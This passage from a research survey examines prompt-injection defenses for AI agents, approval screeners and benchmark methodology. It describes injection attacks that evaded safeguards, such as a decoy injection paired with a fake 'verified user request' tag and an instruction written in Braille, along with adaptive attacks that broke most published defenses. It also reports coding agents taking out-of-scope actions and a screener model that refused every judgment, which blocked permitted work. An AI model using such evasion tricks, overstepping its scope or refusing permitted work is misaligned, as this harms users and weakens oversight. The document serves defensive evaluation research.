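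Progent only checks tool calls, so it can't stop an injection that changes what the agent tells the user. For instance, an injection in a hotel listing could lead an agent to recommend that hotel without making any forbidden tool call.

### CaMeL's record of where data came from

CaMeL also follows the data that goes into each action. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how the system divides the work:

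- A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
- A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts values from it. It can't call tools or give instructions to the planner.
- An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
- Before each tool call, a policy checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

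An injected instruction can't add a step, because the planner never reads it, but it can still corrupt a value, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. In the banking example, the account number would carry a label showing that it came from the file. A policy could block payments to any account the user hadn't named. That would stop payment of the altered bill, but also of a genuine bill from a new company, so strict policies can reduce utility.

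*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results that CaMeL's developers reported. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injections of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded.

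Later tests found a much greater loss of utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran both systems' released code on the full original version of AgentDojo:

| System | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

The researchers had to adapt both systems to fit their test, which may have lowered the scores. CaMeL's utility also depends heavily on the model, and its developers got the 77% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) likewise reports 31.0% utility for CaMeL, and an average running time of 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for its own system.

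### The firewalls study

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked whether agents need such elaborate designs to pass the usual tests. They built two "firewalls", each a language model with a short prompt. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from a tool call before the call runs. Before the agent sees the tool's output, the Sanitizer rewrites it to leave out instructions unrelated to the user's task. Neither firewall needs a custom interpreter, task-specific policies or changes to the agent.

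These are the main results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Safeguard | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Melon-Aug (copied) | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |
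| PromptArmor (copied) | not given | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL (copied) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's benefit depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| CaMeL compared with | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility without attack | Change in utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 57.7 points | −29.4 points | +4.5 points |
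| Tool filter | 6.8 points | −19.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Sanitizer | 0 points | −20.5 points | −14.7 points |

A paper that compared CaMeL only with the undefended agent could report that it reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. The tool filter achieved most of that reduction, and the Sanitizer achieved all of it with less loss of utility. However, the Sanitizer more than tripled the time GPT-4o took to complete the benchmark without attacks, from 511 to 1,697 seconds.

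On τ-bench, to which the researchers had added attempts to steal data, the Sanitizer also cut attack success from 56.1% to zero and raised utility without attack from 51.7% to 59.1%. It was less effective on Agent Security Bench, where attack success remained at 16.3%.

### Rows copied from other papers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results for CaMeL, PromptArmor and Melon-Aug, so they used the published figures and marked them as copied. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected text. Melon-Aug is a version of Melon, a safeguard that reruns the agent's steps to check for injections.

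Several unmarked rows also seem to come from an earlier paper, since the attack figures for the undefended agent, the tool filter and the other older safeguards match those that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. But the undefended agent's utility without attack, 83.0%, comes from the newer study's own runs. The 2024 figure for GPT-4o was 69.0%. The tool filter therefore appears to lower utility by 10 points when compared with the newer figure, but to raise it by 4 points when compared with the 2024 one.

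The undefended attack success rate is no more stable. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it is 57.7% in this table, 39.9% in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and 34.2% in the detailed results of the firewalls study, which used a different attack. The reported gain from a safeguard that stopped every attack could differ by more than 20 points depending on which of these baselines its developers used.

The tool filter's results also vary. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that the filter had an attack success rate of 0.8% and a utility under attack of 18.8%, compared with 6.8% and 56.3% in the table above. Using the *PromptArmor* figures, CaMeL would barely improve on the filter's security but would complete nearly three times as many tasks under attack.

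*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) avoids these problems by doing new runs of an undefended agent, the tool filter and two policies that track data. Each arm used the same version of GPT-4o and faced the same attack in five separate runs of the benchmark. The paper also tested each arm with and without a prompt that repeats the user's request, to check whether a policy still helped when the agent had that simple protection.

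### Repairing the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in the benchmarks that distorted both utility and attack success.

In AgentDojo, some injections replaced information that the agent needed. In one version of the banking task, the attacker's text overwrote the amount and account number on the bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack couldn't pay it. Some graders were also too strict. One task asked the agent to send Alice a summary, and the grader required exactly one new message in her inbox. If the agent sent the summary but also followed an injected instruction to send her a link, it got no credit for the summary.

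Repairing these faults changed how much the Sanitizer seemed to help:

| Utility under attack (GPT-4o) | Original AgentDojo | Repaired AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| Sanitizer | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Difference | 7.1 points | 0.4 points |

The Sanitizer lost almost all of its advantage in utility but kept its advantage in security. Its attack success rate stayed close to zero, while the undefended agent's stayed at about 34%.

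The fault in Agent Security Bench was more serious. The agent chose the tools it needed for each part of a task. The benchmark then added an attacker's tool to that selection and counted the attack as successful if the agent used it. In one example, the benchmark added a loan-fraud tool to the agent's plan for assessing an investment, although the agent hadn't chosen it. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tools, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell from over 70% to 9.25%.

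The undefended attack success rate on the original benchmark was probably a little lower than the 73.6% the paper gives, because its detailed results list that figure for an agent with a simple prompt-based safeguard and give 67.5% for the undefended one. In either case, the repair left much less attack success for a safeguard to reduce. The Sanitizer lowered it by 51 points on the original benchmark, from 67.5% to 16.3%, and by about 7 points on the repaired one, from 9.3% to 2.6%.

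The repair made much less difference to Llama 3.3 70B, whose undefended rate fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%. Llama tended to call every available tool, including the attacker's. The forced tools therefore explain most of GPT-4o's apparent vulnerability but not Llama's. If Shi and colleagues used the original version of this benchmark, the forced tools may also have inflated Progent's result, a fall from 70.3% to 3.9% with GPT-4o.

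### When two safeguards both score zero

CaMeL and the Sanitizer both scored 0% on AgentDojo, but for different reasons. CaMeL's planner never receives the attacker's text, so the text can't give it new instructions, however it is worded. The Sanitizer processes that text and works only if it detects the attack. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't reveal this difference if the Sanitizer detects them all.

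Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer further with attacks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

1. A standard AgentDojo attack.
2. Seven templates that disguise the instruction, for example as a note from the user or an entry in a task queue.
3. A language model that rewrites the attack up to ten times, using past successes and failures, feedback from the safeguard and a description of how it works.

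On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the percentage of cases in which each stage added a success was:

| Safeguard | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

One successful attack used an obvious injection as a decoy, followed by the real instruction inside a tag that described it as a verified request from the user. The Sanitizer deleted the decoy and kept the real instruction. Another was a standard attack written in Braille. The Sanitizer flagged the danger but still translated the Braille into English and passed the translation to the agent.

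The 30% rate may overstate the risk for other kinds of task, because Slack was the easiest setting to attack in the 2024 experiments. In that setting, 92% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded. Still, the 30% rate shows that the Sanitizer's 0% reflected the choice of attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues still describe firewalls as a very strong baseline, which is reasonable as long as the firewalls are tested against strong attacks.

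CaMeL was not run through the three stages, so there is no direct comparison. The argument for CaMeL is that it protects against attacks nobody has written yet, which can justify using it even if a benchmark shows no difference. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the harms that the design rules out. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels (indirect ways for information to leak) in their own system. They also point out that systems like CaMeL treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so the labels are wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text.

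Developers who claim such a guarantee should therefore state exactly which actions it prevents and what it assumes. Other researchers can then check the reasoning and the code for mistakes, as well as counting successful attacks.

### Plotting safety against utility

Plotting each system's utility against its attack success makes the trade-off between safety and utility easier to see. The best systems have high utility and low attack success.

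The plot needs two reference points, the undefended agent and a safeguard that blocks everything. The second stops every attack and normally completes no tasks. Without it, a reader might take an unusable system for a secure one. On τ-bench, for example, an injection detector matched the Sanitizer's 0% attack success, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 6.9% of tasks with the detector, compared with 59.1% with the Sanitizer. InjecAgent, another benchmark in the firewalls study, doesn't measure utility, so its results can't distinguish a good safeguard from one that blocks everything.

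The line between the two reference points shows what an operator could achieve by refusing tasks at random. A safeguard on or above that line would be no better than random refusal. On AgentDojo, randomly refusing half of all tasks would halve the undefended agent's utility to 41.5% and its attack success rate to 28.8%. The injection detector does much better, with the same utility but an attack success rate of 8.0%.

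Evaluators should run the agent that blocks everything instead of assuming it scores zero. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sends empty replies can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

In the AgentDojo results, three of the safeguards with complete figures are on the Pareto frontier for utility without attack and attack success rate, meaning that no other safeguard is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Repeating the user's request has the highest utility, and the Sanitizer has the highest utility among safeguards with no successful attacks. Melon-Aug has slightly higher utility than the Sanitizer and an attack success rate of 1.3%. CaMeL also has no successful attacks, but it is not on the frontier because its utility is lower than the Sanitizer's. Stronger attacks might change which safeguards are on the frontier.

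An operator also needs to know how much a successful attack would cost. Suppose a fraction *p* of tasks carry an attack, each completed task is worth *V* and each successful attack costs *L*. A stricter safeguard is worth its loss of utility when

*L*/*V* > [(1 − *p*)Δ*u* + *p*Δ*u*′] / (*p*Δ*a*)

where Δ*u* is the loss of utility without attack, Δ*u*′ is the loss under attack and Δ*a* is the reduction in attack success. If one task in a hundred carries an attack, the figures in the firewalls study give these thresholds for choosing CaMeL:

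| Alternative to CaMeL | CaMeL is worth choosing if one successful attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | about 50 completed tasks |
| Tool filter | about 280 completed tasks |
| Sanitizer, with 0% attack success | no amount is enough |
| Sanitizer, with 30% attack success | about 70 completed tasks |

The last row assumes that the three-stage attack would succeed as often on every kind of task as it did on Slack, and that CaMeL would still stop every attack. Neither assumption has been tested. The thresholds are also only rough, because they have the same problems as the copied rows. Even so, an operator who would lose the equivalent of 100 tasks to a successful attack would choose CaMeL over no safeguard, and the tool filter over CaMeL.

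## Fixed workflows and human approval as baselines

People can keep an agent on track without a new safeguard by writing the steps in advance and letting the model fill them in, or by letting the model choose its steps and approving the risky ones before they happen. Evaluations often leave out both. Comparing the agent with a fixed workflow shows whether letting it choose its own steps is useful. An approval baseline is also needed because a new safety layer may otherwise get credit for preventing harm that a person would have stopped.

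### Agentless

Guo and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed scripts by feedback, since only an agent changes what it does in response to what it observes.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built an influential workflow for software repair. Coding agents of the time could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and an early mistake could spoil every later step. Agentless always follows the same sequence:

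1. The model reads the problem report and a list of the project's files, and names the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search suggests others, and the workflow keeps three.
2. The model sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads the full code of those parts and chooses where to edit. The workflow samples this choice four times.
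4. For each of the four choices, the model writes ten candidate fixes, 40 in all.
5. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The workflow discards any that don't show the bug in the original code, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The workflow runs the project's existing tests on every fix and keeps the fixes that break the fewest. Of those, it keeps the ones that pass the new test, if any do, and submits the most common.

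With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at an average cost of $0.70. No open-source agent did better. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, resolved 23% at $1.62. Eight closed-source products scored higher, up to 43%, although one was built on Agentless.

AutoCodeRover-v2, the closest open-source agent using GPT-4o, resolved 92 problems, only four fewer than Agentless. Xia and colleagues took the agents' scores from the public leaderboard or from earlier papers, without matching budgets. Some of Agentless's success may come from choosing among 40 candidate fixes rather than from its fixed steps. Agentless produced a bug-reproducing test for 213 problems, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of those tests.

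Even so, the result challenged the assumption that software repair needed an agent. OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding performance of GPT-4o and o1, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version to test a new model. The 32% score is no longer a useful baseline. mini-SWE-agent, the minimal agent described earlier, reached 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, but on different problems and with a much newer model. To test whether the agent's freedom contributed to that score, an evaluator would have to run Agentless with Opus 4.5 on the same problems and give both systems the same budget.

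### From an open instruction to a scripted pipeline

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the many possible levels of freedom between a script and an agent on one task. The agent, Claude Code, had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on each selection and scored it on eight benchmarks. The agent had ten attempts per session, and the session's best score counted.

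The table starts with the most freedom. The last row contains published selection methods that run without an agent.

| Level of guidance | What the agent must do | What it tests | Average score | Best session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | Choose its own approach | What the agent does unaided | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| List of strategies | Consider the list if it wants to | Whether it lacked ideas | 33.8 | 34.0 |
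| Summaries of research papers | Consult them if it wants to | Whether it lacked knowledge | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required reasoning | Cite evidence and write a hypothesis before each change | Whether it lacked discipline | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Required adaptation | Adapt a published method on each attempt | Whether it needs direction about method | 34.0 | 34.9 |
| Fixed selection methods | No agent | Whether an agent adds anything | 32.0 to 33.6 | – |

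The agent and most of the fixed methods beat random selection, which averaged 31.9. But with an open instruction, the agent beat the best fixed method, LESS, by only 0.1. The comparison also favoured the agent, because its score was the best of ten attempts while LESS's was an average of three runs. Taking the best of ten raised even random selection's score by 0.6, to 32.5. LESS used about as much computing power as the agent's ten attempts, so a larger budget doesn't explain why LESS did so well.

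Required adaptation produced the highest single score. In that session, the agent selected examples on which the model made large errors, then removed the worst as probably faulty. With an open instruction, it had mostly adjusted the proportion of data from each source. But the average gain from required adaptation was only 0.3, and results varied too much between sessions for three sessions to establish that gain. Kang and colleagues also point out that the stricter levels changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

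The agent had a clear advantage on a second task, selecting image-caption pairs for pretraining. It scored 0.166 with an open instruction, compared with 0.147 for the best fixed method and 0.125 for random selection. Fixed methods can therefore match an agent on one data-selection task but do worse on another.

This experiment leaves out one level, a scripted pipeline in which Claude fills in steps that people wrote, as GPT-4o does in Agentless. The fixed methods don't use Claude, so the pretraining result could reflect Claude's knowledge as well as its freedom to choose. A scripted pipeline with the same model and budget would separate the two effects.

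### Ways to approve an action

The simplest approval step asks a person about every action that could do damage, and there are four common alternatives:

- **Approve everything.** This is the same as having no approval step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions.
- **Approve only listed actions**, such as reading files. Long lists can defeat the purpose. Many Claude Code users had added rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.
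- **Approve by rule**, for example by checking a payment's recipient. Rules can miss permission that a user gave in ordinary language. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), that caused 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms.
- **Let a model screen the actions first.** The screener can block an action itself or send it to a person.

Claude Code's auto mode combines the last three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that built-in rules immediately allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. A model quickly decides whether to allow everything else, and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it evaluates the same information again with more reasoning. The agent can look for another way to do a blocked task, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

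According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. A paper that proposes a new screener for coding agents should therefore compare it with three baselines: an existing screener, a person who approves actions, and an agent with no approval step.

### What to measure

Five measures cover the main benefits and costs:

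- harmful actions caught, as a share of all the harmful actions proposed
- harmless actions blocked, as a share of all the harmless actions proposed
- prompts per task, meaning how often a person has to answer
- reviewer time per task
- completed tasks

Blocking a harmless action does little harm if the agent finds another route, but it can also make the whole task fail, so evaluators have to count completed tasks separately from false blocks. Frequent false blocks can also reduce safety. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that frustrated users may turn the safeguard off or grant broader permissions.

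Approval rates are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later 97%. These figures alone don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of proposed actions if 2% were harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of individual actions. That gap is more suggestive of carelessness, although plans also give people more to disagree with.

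### Evidence on reviewer fatigue

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed level.

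This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they have to approve many routine ones. It is weaker evidence about careful engineers, because the testers were not protecting their own code. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and the results don't include how many harmless commands each side would have blocked.

Anthropic's analysis of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

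Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of fatigue in code review, where people judge finished work. They studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments per review by the end, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. However, the study did not measure code quality, and improvements in the AI-written code could also explain the higher approval rate.

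Some approval prompts are hard for even an attentive reviewer to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A fair approval baseline should therefore show the reviewer what an action will change.

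It should also avoid unnecessary prompts. As the previous section described, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. If attention falls as prompts accumulate, a reviewer working with a sandbox may also catch a larger share of harmful actions, although the 84% figure doesn't measure this. People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. An evaluation that doesn't let people interrupt may underestimate what they can prevent.

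### How good are the screeners?

Auto mode's results depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real employee tool calls that Anthropic treated as harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement over skipping permissions, but arguably worse than having a user carefully check every action.

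Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher miss rates. They gave three coding agents maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, and recorded actions that affected things the user had no right to change. The agents' own screeners made these errors:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
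|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The products can't be ranked from this table because each screener judged its own agent's actions. The tasks were also unusually difficult to judge, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits.

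When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, the screeners' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The screeners also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents then repeated all 128 maintenance tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action. Without the stated limits, 13 to 54 of each agent's tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change.

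A clear instruction is therefore a very strong baseline for this kind of mistake, and it takes almost no effort to add. The researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users would probably leave gaps. The test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the screener. Still, if a new screener beats an old one only when the limits are missing, it may be solving a problem that users could mostly avoid by stating them.

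### A worked example

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. Human reviewers catch 60% of the harmful requests, or 12, and a new screener catches 70%, or 14. The screener therefore stops 14 more harmful requests than no safeguard would, but only 2 more than ordinary human approval.

The other measures can matter more than those two actions. Suppose also that a person takes 15 seconds per request and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, while the screener wrongly blocks 2%. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the screener's, the options compare like this:

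| Approval step | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Requests a person reviews | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person reviews everything | 12 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 h 10 min |
| Screener alone | 14 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Person reviews what the screener flags | 8 | 0 | 34 | 8 min |
| Person reviews what the screener allows | 18 | 29 | 966 | 4 h |

The screener's main advantage over a person is that it saves four hours. Letting a person overrule it nearly eliminates false blocks but also lets through six harmful actions that the screener had caught. A person with only 34 requests to review might be more careful than this, which is a good reason to measure the catch rate separately for each arrangement.

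The row with 18 catches is probably too optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so adding a person gave less protection than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

### Simulated reviewers

Human reviewers are expensive, so researchers sometimes replace them with a program that gives the same answer every time. Either answer distorts the comparison.

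A simulated reviewer who always accepts catches no harmful actions, so using one as the baseline in the worked example would raise the screener's gain from 2 back to 14. A reviewer who always refuses would catch all 20 harmful actions but also block all 980 harmless ones. Compared with that baseline, the new screener would look far more useful than "human approval", although no real reviewer behaves that way. If the always-refusing reviewer is instead part of the new system, the system will look extremely safe on any test that counts only harmful actions.

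When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's screener, it approved only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 10 for the default model. This improvement in safety came entirely from refusals. Opus declined to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

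One remedy is to test harmful and permitted actions in pairs. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives each pair the score

*C* = (1 − *D*)*A*

where *D* is 1 if the prohibited action goes ahead and *A* is 1 if the permitted one succeeds. Refusing everything gives (1 − 0) × 0 = 0, and accepting everything gives (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. Only a reviewer who can tell the two actions apart scores 1.

A simulated reviewer can also be set to make mistakes at rates measured in people. Those rates vary widely, so evaluators should try several. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 3 of the 20 in the example, and the screener's gain would be 11 instead of 2. The assumed catch rate would then affect the result more than a modest improvement in the screener would.

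The reviewers being compared should also receive the same proposals. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for most of its baselines by changing only the approval step within a shared scaffold. If a reviewer blocks a command, the scaffold reverses the command's effects and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then continue, and the evaluator can see whether it still completes the task.

### The Bounded Autonomy study

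In the business-software experiment that opened the previous section, Sohail and Haider's full system held multi-step work until a person confirmed it. In the comparison arm, a program confirmed everything in under 10 milliseconds. That arm also lacked permission filtering and validation.

Both arms ran 25 tasks once each with GPT-4o-mini. The full system completed six more than the comparison arm, which changed the wrong record twice. The largest differences were in tasks with ambiguous names and tasks with several steps. In one task, the user asked to update John's phone number, but three clients were called John. The full system listed all three and let the user choose. The comparison arm picked the wrong John and reported success.

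People had to step in on 8 of the 25 tasks with the full system and on none in the comparison arm. Some of the six extra completed tasks may therefore be due to human help, and the results don't include how long that help took. Sohail and Haider also report that the full system was 13.5 times as fast as a person working alone, but they based the human times on industry figures instead of timing anyone.

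All multi-step tasks with automatic confirmation failed. Sohail and Haider suggest that the pause for confirmation gave the model a more reliable rhythm. If so, a pause with no reviewer should help just as much, but they didn't test one.

The paper proposes, as future work, a more informative experiment that would switch off one safeguard at a time and run each safety-critical task three times. It nevertheless concludes that disabling each safeguard increased the kind of failure it was meant to prevent without affecting other kinds of failure. The experiment it ran can't support that conclusion, because it switched off all three safeguards together.

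The most useful baseline for an operator is an ordinary confirmation screen that shows which record is about to change, but neither the experiment nor the proposal includes it. If people using that screen had noticed both wrong records, the full system would have had no safety advantage on these 25 tasks, though it might still have completed more of them or taken less of people's time.

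## Attacking both systems with equal effort

The attack success rate against a safeguard depends on who attacks it. Benchmarks mostly use static attacks, which were written before the safeguards they test. A fair comparison needs adaptive attacks against both the safeguard and the baseline.

### Why old attacks flatter new safeguards

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed, hand-written template. Developers can run it against a new safeguard as often as they like before publishing, and some train their filters or models on similar templates. The attack success rate may then be close to zero because the safeguard recognises the wording, even if a reworded version would get through.

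Fixed attacks also stop working as models improve. In *AutoDojo*, the template succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no safeguard, so any safeguard added to that model would have looked nearly perfect. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Static disguises almost never worked against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

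Image-recognition researchers met this problem years earlier. Many of their defences withstood fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack. *AutoDojo* recounts that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the safeguards add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter text and some look for signs that an injection has changed the agent's behaviour. Most of the papers that introduced these safeguards had reported attack success rates near zero.

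The researchers used three kinds of automated attack method, all of which repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and revise the most promising attempts. For each safeguard, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a safeguard was running.

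Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defenses. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% in its developers' static test. PIGuard, the injection detector described earlier, had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%. Together, the contestants beat every challenge they were given.

The contestants and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could work on a scenario and the search ran only once. The best single contestant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

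Nasr and colleagues left out safeguards that set the agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, such as the tool filter and CaMeL, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Attacking the baseline as well

Nasr and colleagues also ran their search against agents with no safeguard. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Safeguard | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries before a success |
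|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (a detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Melon | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Repeating the user's request had halved attack success in the firewalls study, and a version of Melon was on that study's Pareto frontier, but neither defense did much to stop the adaptive search.

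The benefit of a safeguard depends on which attack each arm faces:

| Attack on the undefended agent | Attack on the safeguard | Reduction from PIGuard | Reduction from Melon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 30 points | 30 points |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 29 points | 11 points |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 100 points | 100 points |
| Fixed | Adaptive | −41 points | −59 points |

Only the first two rows are fair comparisons. In the last row, both safeguards appear to make the agent less safe, but only because they faced a stronger attack than the baseline did. PIGuard and Melon looked equally good against the fixed attack, but PIGuard stopped more attacks in the adaptive search. It also lowered utility by 35 points, compared with about 16 for Melon.

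With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a safeguard, so its results can't be used to compare the safeguards. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time both with no safeguard and with PromptGuard, and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting may help somewhat on this model, although it barely helped on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

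### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* gives the attacker much less. A language model writes an injection, learns only how many times it succeeded, and tries again, up to six times for each target. It can't see the agent's reasoning or find out which safeguard is running. The researchers tested ten safeguards on five models, using 389 security cases from AgentDojo, and repeated part of the test on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. These are results from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

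| Safeguard | How it works | Utility without attack | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
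| ROPE | Restricts actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filters lost much of their apparent protection, while the protection from safeguards that restrict actions changed little. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some researchers, so ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation. Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, where it cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7% and still let through 12.7% of adaptive attacks.

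The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one, as in the first row. *AutoDojo* starts from existing attacks but reports only newly written ones, to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would keep an old attack if it worked better.

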